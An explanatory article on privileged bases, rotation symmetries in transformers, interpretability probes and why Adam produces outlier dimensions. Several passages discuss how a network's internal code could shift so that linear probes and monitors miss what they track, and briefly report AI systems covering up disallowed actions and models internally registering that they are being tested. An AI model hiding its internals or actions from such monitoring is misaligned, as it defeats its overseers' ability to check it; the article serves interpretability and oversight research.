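# Privileged bases and whether a neural network could make its internals unreadable

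## How a network's internal state is written down and read

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes another list from it using *weights*, which are numbers that training has adjusted over many examples. The list that a layer computes for one input is an *activation*. Nobody chooses how an activation encodes information, and training favours good outputs regardless of which internal code produces them.

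Engineers can copy out every number in an activation exactly, but working out what the numbers stand for is much harder, partly because the same state can be described equally exactly in many coordinate systems. In some layers, one of these systems is a *privileged basis*, meaning that the architecture or the training process treats its axes differently from other directions. Whether such axes exist, and whether they mean anything, affects how people try to read networks and how easily the internal code could change without their noticing.

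### One point in two sets of axes

An activation of n numbers is a vector, or a point in n-dimensional space. A *basis* is the set of axes used to give the point's coordinates. The obvious choice is the *native basis*, whose coordinates are the numbers the computer stores, one for each unit.

Take a layer with only two units, whose values for some input are 3 and 4. In the native basis the activation is x = (3, 4). Now draw a second pair of perpendicular axes through the same origin, the first along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the second along (−0.8, 0.6). Each new coordinate is the dot product of x with a new axis (multiply matching entries, then add):

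- first coordinate: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5
- second coordinate: −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 0

The point has not moved, but its coordinates are now (5, 0). Someone reading the coordinates one at a time would find both units active in the native basis, but only the first coordinate nonzero in the new one. Both descriptions are correct, because whether a coordinate is zero depends on the choice of axes as well as on the state.

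If the new axes are the rows of a matrix R, then Rx = (5, 0). R is an *orthogonal* matrix, meaning its rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. It follows that RᵀR = I, where Rᵀ is R with its rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. A change of axes by an orthogonal matrix is called a *rotation* here, even if it includes a mirror flip. Rotations preserve lengths, angles and dot products. The point is at distance 5 from the origin in both sets of axes. The dot product of w = (1, 2) and x is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. In the new axes w becomes (2.2, 0.4), and the dot product is still 2.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 11.

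So far the rotation has changed only the description, but an engineer can also build it into the network so that the units actually hold 5 and 0. If the next layer computes Ax, where A is a weight matrix, then replacing A with ARᵀ cancels the rotation exactly, since (ARᵀ)(Rx) = Ax. The output stays the same for every input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that multiplying word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words, by an invertible matrix M and the following weights by its inverse gives an identical model with entirely different coordinates. The cancellation works because one matrix feeds directly into the other. A nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately between them would usually prevent this.

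Researchers usually look for directions in an activation rather than individual coordinates. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, and Elhage and colleagues work from the hypothesis that each feature i has its own direction dᵢ. An activation is then a sum f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where fᵢ is how strongly feature i is present. A famous early example comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen". A feature's direction may coincide with a native axis, but the hypothesis doesn't require it to. There is no agreed definition of a feature, and Elhage and colleagues consider three and adopt one only loosely.

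### Inside a transformer

Large language models are mostly *transformers*. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next in terms of the *residual stream*, the running sum of that starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Every layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, computes something, and writes the result back by adding it. Leaving aside a rescaling step, a standard block does this twice:

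- x ← x + Attention(x)
- x ← x + MLP(x)

After the last block, a matrix turns the stream into a score for each possible next token. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 blocks.

Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer has several *heads* working in parallel, and each head copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. A head handles only a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, while the full stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

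MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers work on each token separately. In the simplest version, the layer computes a = φ(W_in x) and adds W_out a to the stream, where φ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each entry of its input independently. Each entry of a is a *neuron*. Some current models use slightly more elaborate neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studies Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in which a neuron applies the nonlinear function to one weighted sum of the stream and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum.

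Neurons and stream coordinates are both entries in a list, but they differ because no nonlinear function acts on the stream coordinate by coordinate. Elhage and colleagues conclude that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 neurons have written to the stream for every dimension in it. This crowding is one reason to expect *superposition*, in which a model stores more features than there are dimensions by using directions that are not perpendicular.

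### Tools for reading activations

Developers already watch what language models write, including the step-by-step reasoning many produce before answering, but this source is becoming less dependable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of a predecessor. Lindsey also describes a growing need for forensic work, after incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted from the long-term aim of explaining networks completely towards tools that help with safety now. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift a year earlier, in *A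 Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

A model's activations can contain information that its text leaves out. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues reported in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that they had trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the words alone. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model's internal state represented that it was probably being tested, though its text did not mention this. Because the descriptions sometimes include false details, the researchers looked for recurring themes and checked them by other methods. Most work on reading networks uses simpler procedures.

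The simplest is the *linear probe*. It takes an activation x and computes a score

w · x + b

where w is a list of weights, one per coordinate, and b is a constant. A researcher collects activations from inputs with known labels, say honest and deceptive answers, and fits w and b so that one group scores high and the other low. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method and compared probes to thermometers, which take a measurement without influencing the network. For a long text, a probe can average its score over the tokens and raise an alarm when the result passes a threshold. Because the network has to compute its activations anyway, this costs almost nothing. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, found that refined versions could match language-model monitors at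 less than a ten-thousandth of the cost when looking for requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google now runs such probes on its Gemini models. They also found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones.

Researchers usually grade a probe by its *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a value near 0 means that the probe ranks the examples almost perfectly backwards. A probe with a high AUC can still work poorly as a monitor, because AUC averages over all possible thresholds and a monitor runs at only one. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, a probe for falsified reports had an AUC of 0.979. With the threshold set so that 2% of neutral turns would trigger it, the probe caught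 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it caught 18.9%.

A linear probe measures how well a weighted sum of an activation's values can predict something, not how much information the activation contains. When Alain and Bengio fitted probes throughout the image classifier ResNet-50, the error in naming the pictured object fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. No layer can add information about the input that the layer before it lacked, so the later layers had put the existing information into a form that a weighted sum could use. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the raw bytes of an image file. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the danger in time to run.

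Unlike a probe, a *sparse autoencoder* needs no labelled examples of what it is to find. It is a second, much simpler network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. For each dictionary entry i, the autoencoder computes a strength fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ), where eᵢ and cᵢ are learned. It then forms the reconstruction x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the dᵢ are the dictionary's directions. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the strengths, which drives most of them to zero. The largest of three dictionaries had about 34 million entries, though on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. One entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in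 both images and text. The reading was far from complete. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and about 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

*Circuit analysis* traces how the parts of a network are connected through its weights. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, describes the aim as finding a sparse part of the network that accounts for a particular behaviour. The standard example is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in small attention-only transformers. If a text contains "Barack Obama" and "Barack" then appears again, a head in an early layer has already written into the stream at "Obama" that the previous token was "Barack". A head in a later layer uses this information to attend to "Obama" and raises the score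 of "Obama" as the next token. The connection between the two heads can be read from the weights by multiplying the matrix the early head writes with and the matrix the later head reads with. Rotating the stream leaves this product unchanged, because R and Rᵀ are adjacent in it and cancel. MLP layers make circuit analysis much harder, because a feature there is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

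### What could go wrong for a reader

Reading a network's internal state would be easier if the native axes were meaningful by themselves, because researchers could then study one neuron at a time without a learned dictionary. For several years, many researchers thought this was hopeless in language models, and superposition was the leading explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now argues that they misread the evidence and that most neurons in modern models have one main function. The neuron-by-neuron study by Tigges and colleagues supports this view. Are the axes meaningful, and in which parts of a network?

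The other question is whether a probe still works after the network changes. Suppose a monitor for the two-unit layer uses the probe w = (1, 2) with b = 0, and someone then builds the rotation R into the network. The input that used to score 11 now scores 1 × 5 + 2 × 0 = 5, although the network behaves exactly as before. If the alarm threshold is 8, the monitor now misses this input. A researcher who refitted the probe on the new activations could recover w = (2.2, 0.4) and the old score.

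Such failures are easy to misread. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a language model internally represents the true answer while giving a false one. Probes fitted only on cases where the model complied had an AUC near zero at the final layer once the model was deceptive, while probes fitted on a mixture of compliant and deceptive cases reached 1.000 at the same layer. When a model answers truthfully, the true answer and the answer it gives are the same, so a probe fitted only on such cases can end up tracking either. The near-zero AUC therefore doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

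In both cases, a better-fitted probe could still easily recover the information. Could training pressure, or a person trying to defeat monitoring, change a network's internal code without changing its behaviour, so that neither a refitted linear probe nor any other reader people could build in practice would recover the information?

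## When the architecture makes some coordinates special

How much a network could rearrange its internal code without changing its behaviour depends first on which changes the surrounding weights can cancel. These weights can cancel any rotation in some parts of a transformer, but almost none in the parts that have a privileged basis.

### What makes a basis privileged

The term "privileged basis" comes from the 2021 transformer-circuits framework, where Elhage and colleagues wrote that one occurs when some aspect of the architecture encourages features to line up with the native axes. A year later, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, they wrote more carefully that something about the architecture makes the native axes special, which potentially encourages features to line up with them. Their usual example is an activation function, such as φ in an MLP layer. The later wording is more useful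 because it separates a fact about the architecture from a prediction about its effect on the learned features.

We can test directly whether an architecture privileges the native axes of an activation x by replacing x with Mx, where M is an invertible matrix, and checking whether a change to the surrounding weights can restore the original output for every input. If it can for every rotation M, the architecture gives the native axes no special role, but if it can only when M reorders or rescales the coordinates, those axes are privileged.

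Passing or failing this test doesn't determine where features lie. *Toy Models* calls a representation basis-aligned if every feature direction is a native axis, and partially aligned if every feature direction has only a few nonzero coordinates. A privileged basis guarantees neither. A layer with two units can't give each of five features its own axis, even if its basis is privileged. Some features don't have a single direction at all. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) cites the two-dimensional circles that language models use to represent days and months.

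The test also doesn't show whether a person could understand an axis. A feature might lie exactly on a privileged axis and mean nothing to anyone. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and might rely on a chemical structure that people don't yet understand. Conversely, the direction from "man" to "woman" in word embeddings is easy to interpret, even though word embeddings have no privileged axes.

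Causal importance is also separate from privilege. A direction is causally important if moving the activation along it changes the output. Moving along a random direction in the residual stream usually changes the output, even though the architecture privileges no direction there. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero has a privileged axis but no effect on the output.

In the 2021 framework, a transformer's tokens, attention patterns and MLP neurons have a privileged basis, but the residual stream and the vectors inside an attention head don't. Tokens have one axis per vocabulary entry, and attention patterns have one per position in the text. The algebra supports this classification, with one qualification about attention.

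### Rotating the residual stream

Leave normalization aside for a moment. Let E be the matrix that supplies each token's starting vector and U the matrix that turns the final stream into scores. Choose a rotation R and edit the weights as follows:

- multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by R, so that E becomes RE and W_out becomes RW_out
- multiply every matrix that reads from the stream by Rᵀ on the other side, so that W_in becomes W_inRᵀ and U becomes URᵀ

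The starting vector is now Rx instead of x. The first MLP layer computes W_inRᵀRx, which equals W_in x, so its neurons hold exactly the values they held before. The layer then writes RW_out a, and the stream becomes

Rx + RW_out a = R(x + W_out a)

The result is the old stream rotated by R, so the next layer receives a rotated input, as the first did. Attention layers work the same way. At the end, URᵀRx = Ux, so the scores are unchanged. All layers must share one R because each reads the sum of everything written earlier.

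This argument works for any invertible matrix R, with its inverse in place of Rᵀ, but normalization narrows the choice. Before a layer reads the stream, many transformers apply RMSNorm, which divides x by its root mean square, ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the length of x and d is the number of dimensions. A rotation preserves length, so RMSNorm(Rx) = R RMSNorm(x), and the Rᵀ in the reading matrix still cancels R. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that any such rotation of the stream leaves an RMSNorm transformer's output unchanged. Stretching a coordinate, however, can give vectors of equal length different lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, but doubling the first coordinate gives (6, 4), of length about 7.2, and (8, 3), of length about 8.5. RMSNorm would then divide the two by different amounts, and no fixed matrix in the next layer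 could correct that for every input.

In real models, RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned scale gᵢ after dividing. This stretches the vector along the native axes, and stretching then rotating generally gives a different result from rotating then stretching. But the next operation multiplies by W_in, so an engineer can replace W_in with the product W_in diag(g), where diag(g) has the scales on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and set every scale to 1. The network still computes the same function, and the rotation again leaves its output unchanged.

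LayerNorm, an older alternative, first subtracts the mean of the coordinates from each of them. For (3, 4) the mean is 3.5, so the result is (−0.5, 0.5). Rotating this result as in the earlier two-unit example gives (0.1, 0.7). If we rotate first, (3, 4) becomes (5, 0), whose mean is 2.5, and subtracting the mean gives (2.5, −2.5). The order matters because, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, subtracting the mean treats one direction, (1, 1, …, 1), differently from all others. This direction isn't one of the native axes.

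Even this direction can be removed. Every layer that reads the stream subtracts the mean, so Ashkboos and colleagues subtract it earlier by building the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. The stream then always has mean zero, and LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm with scales and offsets that the next matrix can absorb. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends the argument to wider streams. The matrix it applies to the stream can have more rows than columns, provided the columns are perpendicular and have length 1, so a model with a wider stream can compute the same function.

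Engineers already use this freedom. Ashkboos and colleagues rotate the stream to concentrate its variance in a few coordinates, then delete the rest. They removed up to 25% of the parameters of Meta's Llama 2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on a set of tasks. *QuaRot* (2024) folds the learned scales into neighbouring weights, then rotates models so that they can run on 4-bit numbers.

Computers round their numbers, so an identity that is exact on paper might fail slightly in a real model. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tested this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* by applying random rotations to the weights of a trained transformer with 200 million parameters, which used a version of RMSNorm with one scale for all coordinates. The loss was about 3.02 before rotation and tended to rise afterwards, but by far less than it varies between training runs with different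 random starting weights.

### Inside an attention head

A head computes a query q = W_Q x for the current token and a key k = W_K x for each token it might attend to. The dot product q · k is the score that determines how much attention that token gets. Queries and keys affect the head's output only through these scores, so they can be transformed by any invertible matrix Λ, not just a rotation. If W_Q is multiplied by Λ and W_K by the transpose of Λ's inverse, the two changes cancel and every score stays the same.

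Suppose q = (1, 2) and k = (3, 1), which gives a score of 5. If we multiply the first coordinate of every query by 10 and divide the first coordinate of every key by 10, the vectors become (10, 2) and (0.3, 1), and the score is still 3 + 2 = 5. But the geometry of the keys changes a lot. The keys (3, 1) and (1, 3) become (0.3, 1) and (0.1, 3), and the cosine of the angle between them rises from 0.6 to 0.97.

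The weights that control what information a head copies between tokens can be changed in a similar way. Each token supplies a value vector v = W_V x, the head takes a weighted average of these vectors, and W_O writes the result to the stream. Averaging commutes with matrix multiplication, so multiplying W_V by any invertible matrix and W_O by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. For a head with 128 dimensions, the invertible matrix for the queries and keys and the one for the values each have 128², or 16,384, free entries. Apart from a negligible set of weight settings, these changes and the reordering of heads are the only ones that preserve a basic attention layer's function. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) start from that result in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* and study what happens when the layer also has to account for word order.

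The answer depends on the method. The original transformer added a position-dependent vector to each token at the input, and this leaves the freedom inside the heads as it was. Many current models use rotary position encoding, which groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Every pair turns at its own speed. The score between a query at position t and a key at position s becomes

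qᵀ R(s − t) k

where R(s − t) contains all these rotations for the distance between the two tokens. Now R(s − t) stands between the query and the key, and Λ cancels only if it can move past R(s − t) for every distance. A matrix that mixes two pairs can't, because they turn at different speeds. Tran and colleagues prove that what remains is one fixed rotation and one rescaling for each pair. A head with 128 dimensions has 64 pairs, which leaves 128 free numbers out of 16,384. The freedom in the values is untouched.

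Rotary encoding therefore singles out 64 planes, but no axes within them. This qualifies the 2021 list, which Elhage and colleagues drew up while studying models without rotary encoding. Many models also reduce this freedom by letting several heads share one set of keys to save memory, so those heads' coordinates can't be changed independently. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) gives a formula for the freedom that remains. In a rotary layer with 32 heads of 128 dimensions and 8 shared sets of keys, the queries and keys can be changed in 1,024 independent ways without changing the layer's output, compared with 524,288 in a basic layer of the same size.

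Because each plane can be rescaled separately, lengths and angles among keys remain arbitrary even with rotary encoding. Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two models that compute exactly the same function. They propose measuring instead how much a head's scores would change, on average, if one key replaced another, which is the same in both models. They also acknowledge that training produces one particular set of weights, and that the geometry of its keys is a fact about those weights. A reader can use that geometry, but should not assume without checking that it will recur in another training run.

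### Why neurons are different

Let z = W_in x be the input to the nonlinearity φ in an MLP layer, and suppose we replace z with Az. Canceling this change after φ requires a matrix B such that φ(Az) = Bφ(z) for every z. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which matrices A allow this for several common choices of φ.

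ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose A mixes two neurons, so that one new neuron computes max(0, az₁ + bz₂) with a and b both nonzero. This function bends along the slanted line az₁ + bz₂ = 0. A weighted sum of max(0, z₁) and max(0, z₂) can bend only where z₁ or z₂ is zero, so no B can reproduce it. Each row of A must therefore have a single nonzero entry, so A can only reorder the neurons and rescale them. Each scaling factor c must be positive, because max(0, cz) = c max(0, z) fails for negative c.

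A two-unit example shows the failure. In the native axes, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Now rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees first:

- the rotation gives (√2, 0)
- ReLU leaves (√2, 0) alone, since neither entry is negative
- rotating back gives (1, −1)

The −1 that ReLU removed in the native axes is still there, so the next layer receives a different input. Swapping the two units, however, doesn't change the result. The swap gives (−1, 1), ReLU turns this into (0, 1), and swapping back gives (1, 0), as before.

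The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, permits reordering the coordinates but not rescaling them. With no nonlinearity, any invertible matrix works. Godfrey and colleagues also show that, for ReLU, the permitted matrices are enough to identify the native axes.

They then tested whether further training could get around the restriction. In a five-layer image classifier with about 87% accuracy, they transformed the inputs to one ReLU layer, froze the network up to that point and trained the later layers for another 50 epochs (passes through the data). A random reordering with positive rescaling reduced accuracy significantly less than a random rotation did. The later layers could largely undo the reordering and rescaling, but after a rotation, ReLU had already set negative values to zero along the wrong axes.

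Image classifiers of the ResNet family apply a nonlinearity to the running sum itself, so their residual stream has a privileged basis, unlike a transformer's. Rotating a transformer's stream would make a frozen probe on the stream inaccurate, but it would leave the value of every neuron unchanged. Reordering the neurons would make a frozen probe on the neurons inaccurate, because its weights would multiply the wrong ones, but each neuron would still respond to the same inputs. A network therefore can't use exact symmetries to blend its neurons together, though this doesn't rule out a different computation that produces the same behaviour.

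### Do activations gather around the special axes?

A privileged basis gives training a reason to treat some directions differently, but the algebra can't show that training does so. In an ordinary network it is also hard to say what causes any alignment with the native axes, because the activation function acts along the same axes in which the computer stores the numbers. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, separated the two by building networks in which the activation function acts along other axes. The function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, normally acts on each coordinate of x. Bird instead chose a rotated set of perpendicular directions bᵢ and used, in essence,

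σ(x) = Σ tanh(x · bᵢ) bᵢ

If activations gather around the native axes for some reason unrelated to the activation function, they should still do so here. If the activation function is responsible, they should gather around the directions bᵢ.

The networks were small autoencoders, which squeeze an image through a narrow middle layer and then reconstruct it. The images were handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or small photographs (CIFAR). Bird avoided other components that might favour particular axes, including normalization and optimizers that adjust each weight separately. In the main experiment no activation function came before the middle layer, so tanh couldn't directly push the activations there towards the axes, and any clustering had to come from the learned weights.

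Bird made the measurement by sweeping a cone through a full circle in the plane spanned by two of the privileged directions, and recording at each angle the fraction of activations whose direction fell inside the cone. In the main experiment, the cone covered directions within about 26 degrees of its centre. If activations cluster around the privileged directions, the fraction rises every time the cone passes one of them. Bird repeated this for every pair of directions.

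In the main example, a digit autoencoder with 24 units in its middle layer, the fractions were very low before training. After training, they rose and fell in step with the privileged directions. In some planes they peaked at around 90% of the test images, but in many others the peaks stayed close to zero, so the activations had gathered around only some of the axes.

The most informative control used a digit autoencoder with 10 units. Bird made the same measurement around random axes, the native axes and the axes of the activation function. Only the activation function's axes produced a regular oscillation. The native axes showed one small peak, which Bird attributes to chance or a few stray activations. In these networks, the activation function determined where activations gathered, and storage in a particular coordinate system had no noticeable effect by itself.

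Activations don't always line up with the special directions. Bird also tried activation functions built on n + 1 evenly spread directions in n dimensions, like the directions from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners. In the small autoencoders, activations gathered between these directions, while in the larger ones they lined up with them. Bird doesn't know why. With many more directions than dimensions, the result varied from network to network, and some networks showed a pattern only with a wider cone. These results are a good reason to define a privileged basis by how the architecture treats its axes, and to leave open whether features end up on them.

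These are tiny networks with an activation function that nobody would use in practice, and clustering around an axis doesn't show that the axis represents one thing. Still, the experiment establishes that the activation function is a cause of the clustering, which couldn't be established from the algebra alone. Bird lists initialization, normalization and the optimizer among the other things that could privilege axes. In a transformer's residual stream, where no activation function acts, another such cause would have to be responsible for any special coordinates.

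## Why trained transformers have special coordinates that the architecture does not require

An engineer can rotate a transformer's residual stream without changing the model's output, so nothing in the architecture makes one coordinate different from the others. A large feature pointing in an arbitrary direction would spread over all d coordinates, contributing about 1/√d of its size to each. But Tim Dettmers found coordinates in large language models with values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that these *outlier dimensions* are the same for every input, in models including GPT-2 and Llama.

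### Measuring the outliers

Elhage and colleagues tried to find the cause in their 2023 work, in which they rotated a trained transformer. The model's stream had 1,280 dimensions, and they counted a dimension as an outlier if its absolute value ever exceeded 6 in a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers.

A threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also measured *kurtosis*, which compares how heavy a distribution's tails are. For an activation with coordinates xᵢ and mean coordinate μ,

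kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ ÷ [average of (xᵢ − μ)²]²

A few very large coordinates raise the numerator much more than the denominator. Many papers subtract 3 from the ratio and call the result excess kurtosis.

The ratio should be 3 if the axes are not special. One can pick a random direction in many dimensions by drawing every coordinate independently from the same Gaussian and then rescaling the vector, because this distribution looks the same in every rotated set of axes. The coordinates of a random direction therefore behave like samples from a Gaussian. An activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength, and a sum of independent Gaussians is also Gaussian, so the activation's coordinates should behave the same way. For a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the average fourth power is 3σ⁴ and the average square is σ². Dividing the first by the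 square of the second gives 3 for any σ.

Suppose 1,279 of the 1,280 coordinates come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and the last one equals 20. The average fourth power is about 128 and the average square is about 1.31, which gives a kurtosis of about 74. A random rotation spreads the 20 over all the coordinates, typically changing each by about 0.56, and the kurtosis drops to about 3. Elhage and colleagues saw the same pattern in their model, where kurtosis was far above 3 in the native basis and almost exactly 3 after they applied a random rotation to the same activations.

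A kurtosis above 3 is evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule one out, because features whose strengths follow a Gaussian would also produce it. A high value also doesn't show that an outlier dimension represents anything. Researchers compute kurtosis in different ways, so comparing figures within a paper is safer than comparing them between papers. For example, *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) first averages each coordinate's size over many tokens, and its measure equals 1 when all coordinates are equally large.

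### Ruling out normalization and rounding

Outliers don't require a normalization step that treats the axes differently. LayerNorm is such a step, and an obvious possible cause, because its mean subtraction and its separate scale for each coordinate both depend on the axes. The model that Elhage et al. rotated used single-scale RMSNorm instead. It performed as well as one with LayerNorm, and its activations had tails at least as heavy. He et al. removed the learned scale altogether, which produced the highest kurtosis of the normalizations they compared.

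The trained network did not seem to depend on its special coordinates to limit rounding errors, since rotating it barely changed the loss. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and adding a small number to a very large one can lose the small one's last digits. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that a network might therefore do better if it kept large and small features in separate coordinates.

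A transformer's stream can be rotated as freely after training as before, so the outliers don't mean that a trained transformer needs its native axes. The coordinates are special in their statistics. Activations are unusually large along a few directions, and those directions happen to lie close to the axes along which the computer stores the numbers. A rotation keeps the large directions but turns them away from the axes.

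Rounding could still have mattered during training, which also requires calculating gradients. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training two more models with fixed random rotations built in.

In the shared-rotation model, every layer applied the same rotation R when reading from the stream and Rᵀ when writing to it. In exact arithmetic these cancel, which leaves an ordinary transformer except that the computer adds up the stream in different axes. Kurtosis was almost exactly 3 in the stream's stored coordinates, where the outliers should have appeared if rounding in that sum had caused them. The outliers appeared after the layers applied R, in the axes that the layers' weights use, and the tails were about as heavy as in the original model.

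In the independent-rotations model, every read and every write had its own random rotation. The weights can absorb these rotations, so the model could still compute the same functions, but no two layers' weights shared the same axes. Kurtosis in the stream was again almost exactly 3. The activations that layers read from the stream had only slightly heavy tails, mostly in early layers. Large outliers seem to build up only when many layers use the same axes.

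Both models trained as well as the original, so a transformer doesn't need outlier dimensions to learn. Elhage and colleagues ruled out the other explanations they could think of and suspected *Adam*, the standard method for adjusting a transformer's weights, because it treats each weight separately. They had not shown this directly, and they said some other mechanism might be responsible.

### How Adam depends on the axes

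At each training step, the computer calculates the gradient g, which contains one number for every weight and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. An *optimizer* is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The simplest is stochastic gradient descent (SGD):

w ← w − ηg

where η is a small number called the learning rate. Now suppose we write the weights in rotated coordinates, w′ = Rw, and leave the network's function as it was. The gradient becomes g′ = Rg, and the SGD step gives

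Rw − ηRg = R(w − ηg)

This is the old result, rotated. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) repeats the argument at every step to show that the whole training run rotates with the coordinates. Momentum, which replaces the gradient with a weighted sum of past gradients, doesn't change this.

Adam keeps two running averages:

- m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
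- v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
- w ← w − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The numbers β₁ and β₂ are a little below 1, ε is tiny, and the hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. The squaring, the square root and the division all act on each weight separately. This breaks the symmetry, because squaring each entry and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring.

If two weights have gradient (3, 4), then on the first step m̂ = g and v̂ = g², so Adam divides each entry by its own size and moves both weights by η, in the direction −(1, 1). In the rotated axes used earlier, the same gradient is (5, 0), so Adam moves only the first weight. That direction is −(1, 0), or −(0.6, 0.8) in the native axes. Adam's step therefore depends on the axes even though the loss is the same, while SGD moves in the native direction −(3, 4) in both cases.

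*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) points out that Adam commutes with reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. These are exactly the rotations that map the native axes onto one another.

The difference can persist to the end of training. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) works this out for a linear model. Its stand-in for Adam is a rule that moves every weight by the same amount, in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. Suppose the model has to output 1 for the input (3, 4). Starting from zero, this rule ends at the weights (1/7, 1/7). Training in the rotated axes, where the input is (5, 0), ends at (0.2, 0), which is (0.12, 0.16) in the native axes. Both solutions fit the example exactly, but for the new input (1, 0) the first outputs about 0.143 and the second 0.12.

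Singh trained pairs of transformers that started with identical behaviour, but one model in each pair had the queries and keys in its attention heads rotated. With plain gradient descent, the two stayed equivalent apart from rounding error. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, by about 10,000 times as much as a pair that differed only by a perturbation of 10⁻⁷. By the end of training, the matrices that determine the attention scores differed by 56%. When Singh replaced Adam's separate running average for each weight with a single shared one, the pairs no longer diverged.

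Adam also seems to benefit from the native axes. Maes and colleagues rotated the gradient, let Adam compute its step in the rotated space, and rotated the step back. When the rotation mixed weights from the entire network, GPT-2 trained 16% more slowly and an image transformer 96% more slowly. Rotations that mixed only weights leading into the same neuron did no noticeable harm. The rotations that Elhage and colleagues used also kept different layers' weights separate, which may be why their models trained normally.

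### Training without Adam

The evidence so far does not prove that Adam produces outlier dimensions, but this can be tested directly by training the same network with an optimizer that commutes with rotation, such as SGD with momentum. In a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed around 0 with SGD. SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is practical only because the model is so small.

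Kaul and colleagues made a similar comparison with a 130-million-parameter version of GPT-2 whose normalization used a single scale. Average kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70.5 with RMSProp, which also divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. It was 5.0 for SGD with momentum and 3.2 for SGD without momentum, even though the SGD runs were eight times as long. In both experiments, switching the optimizer removed nearly all the effect.

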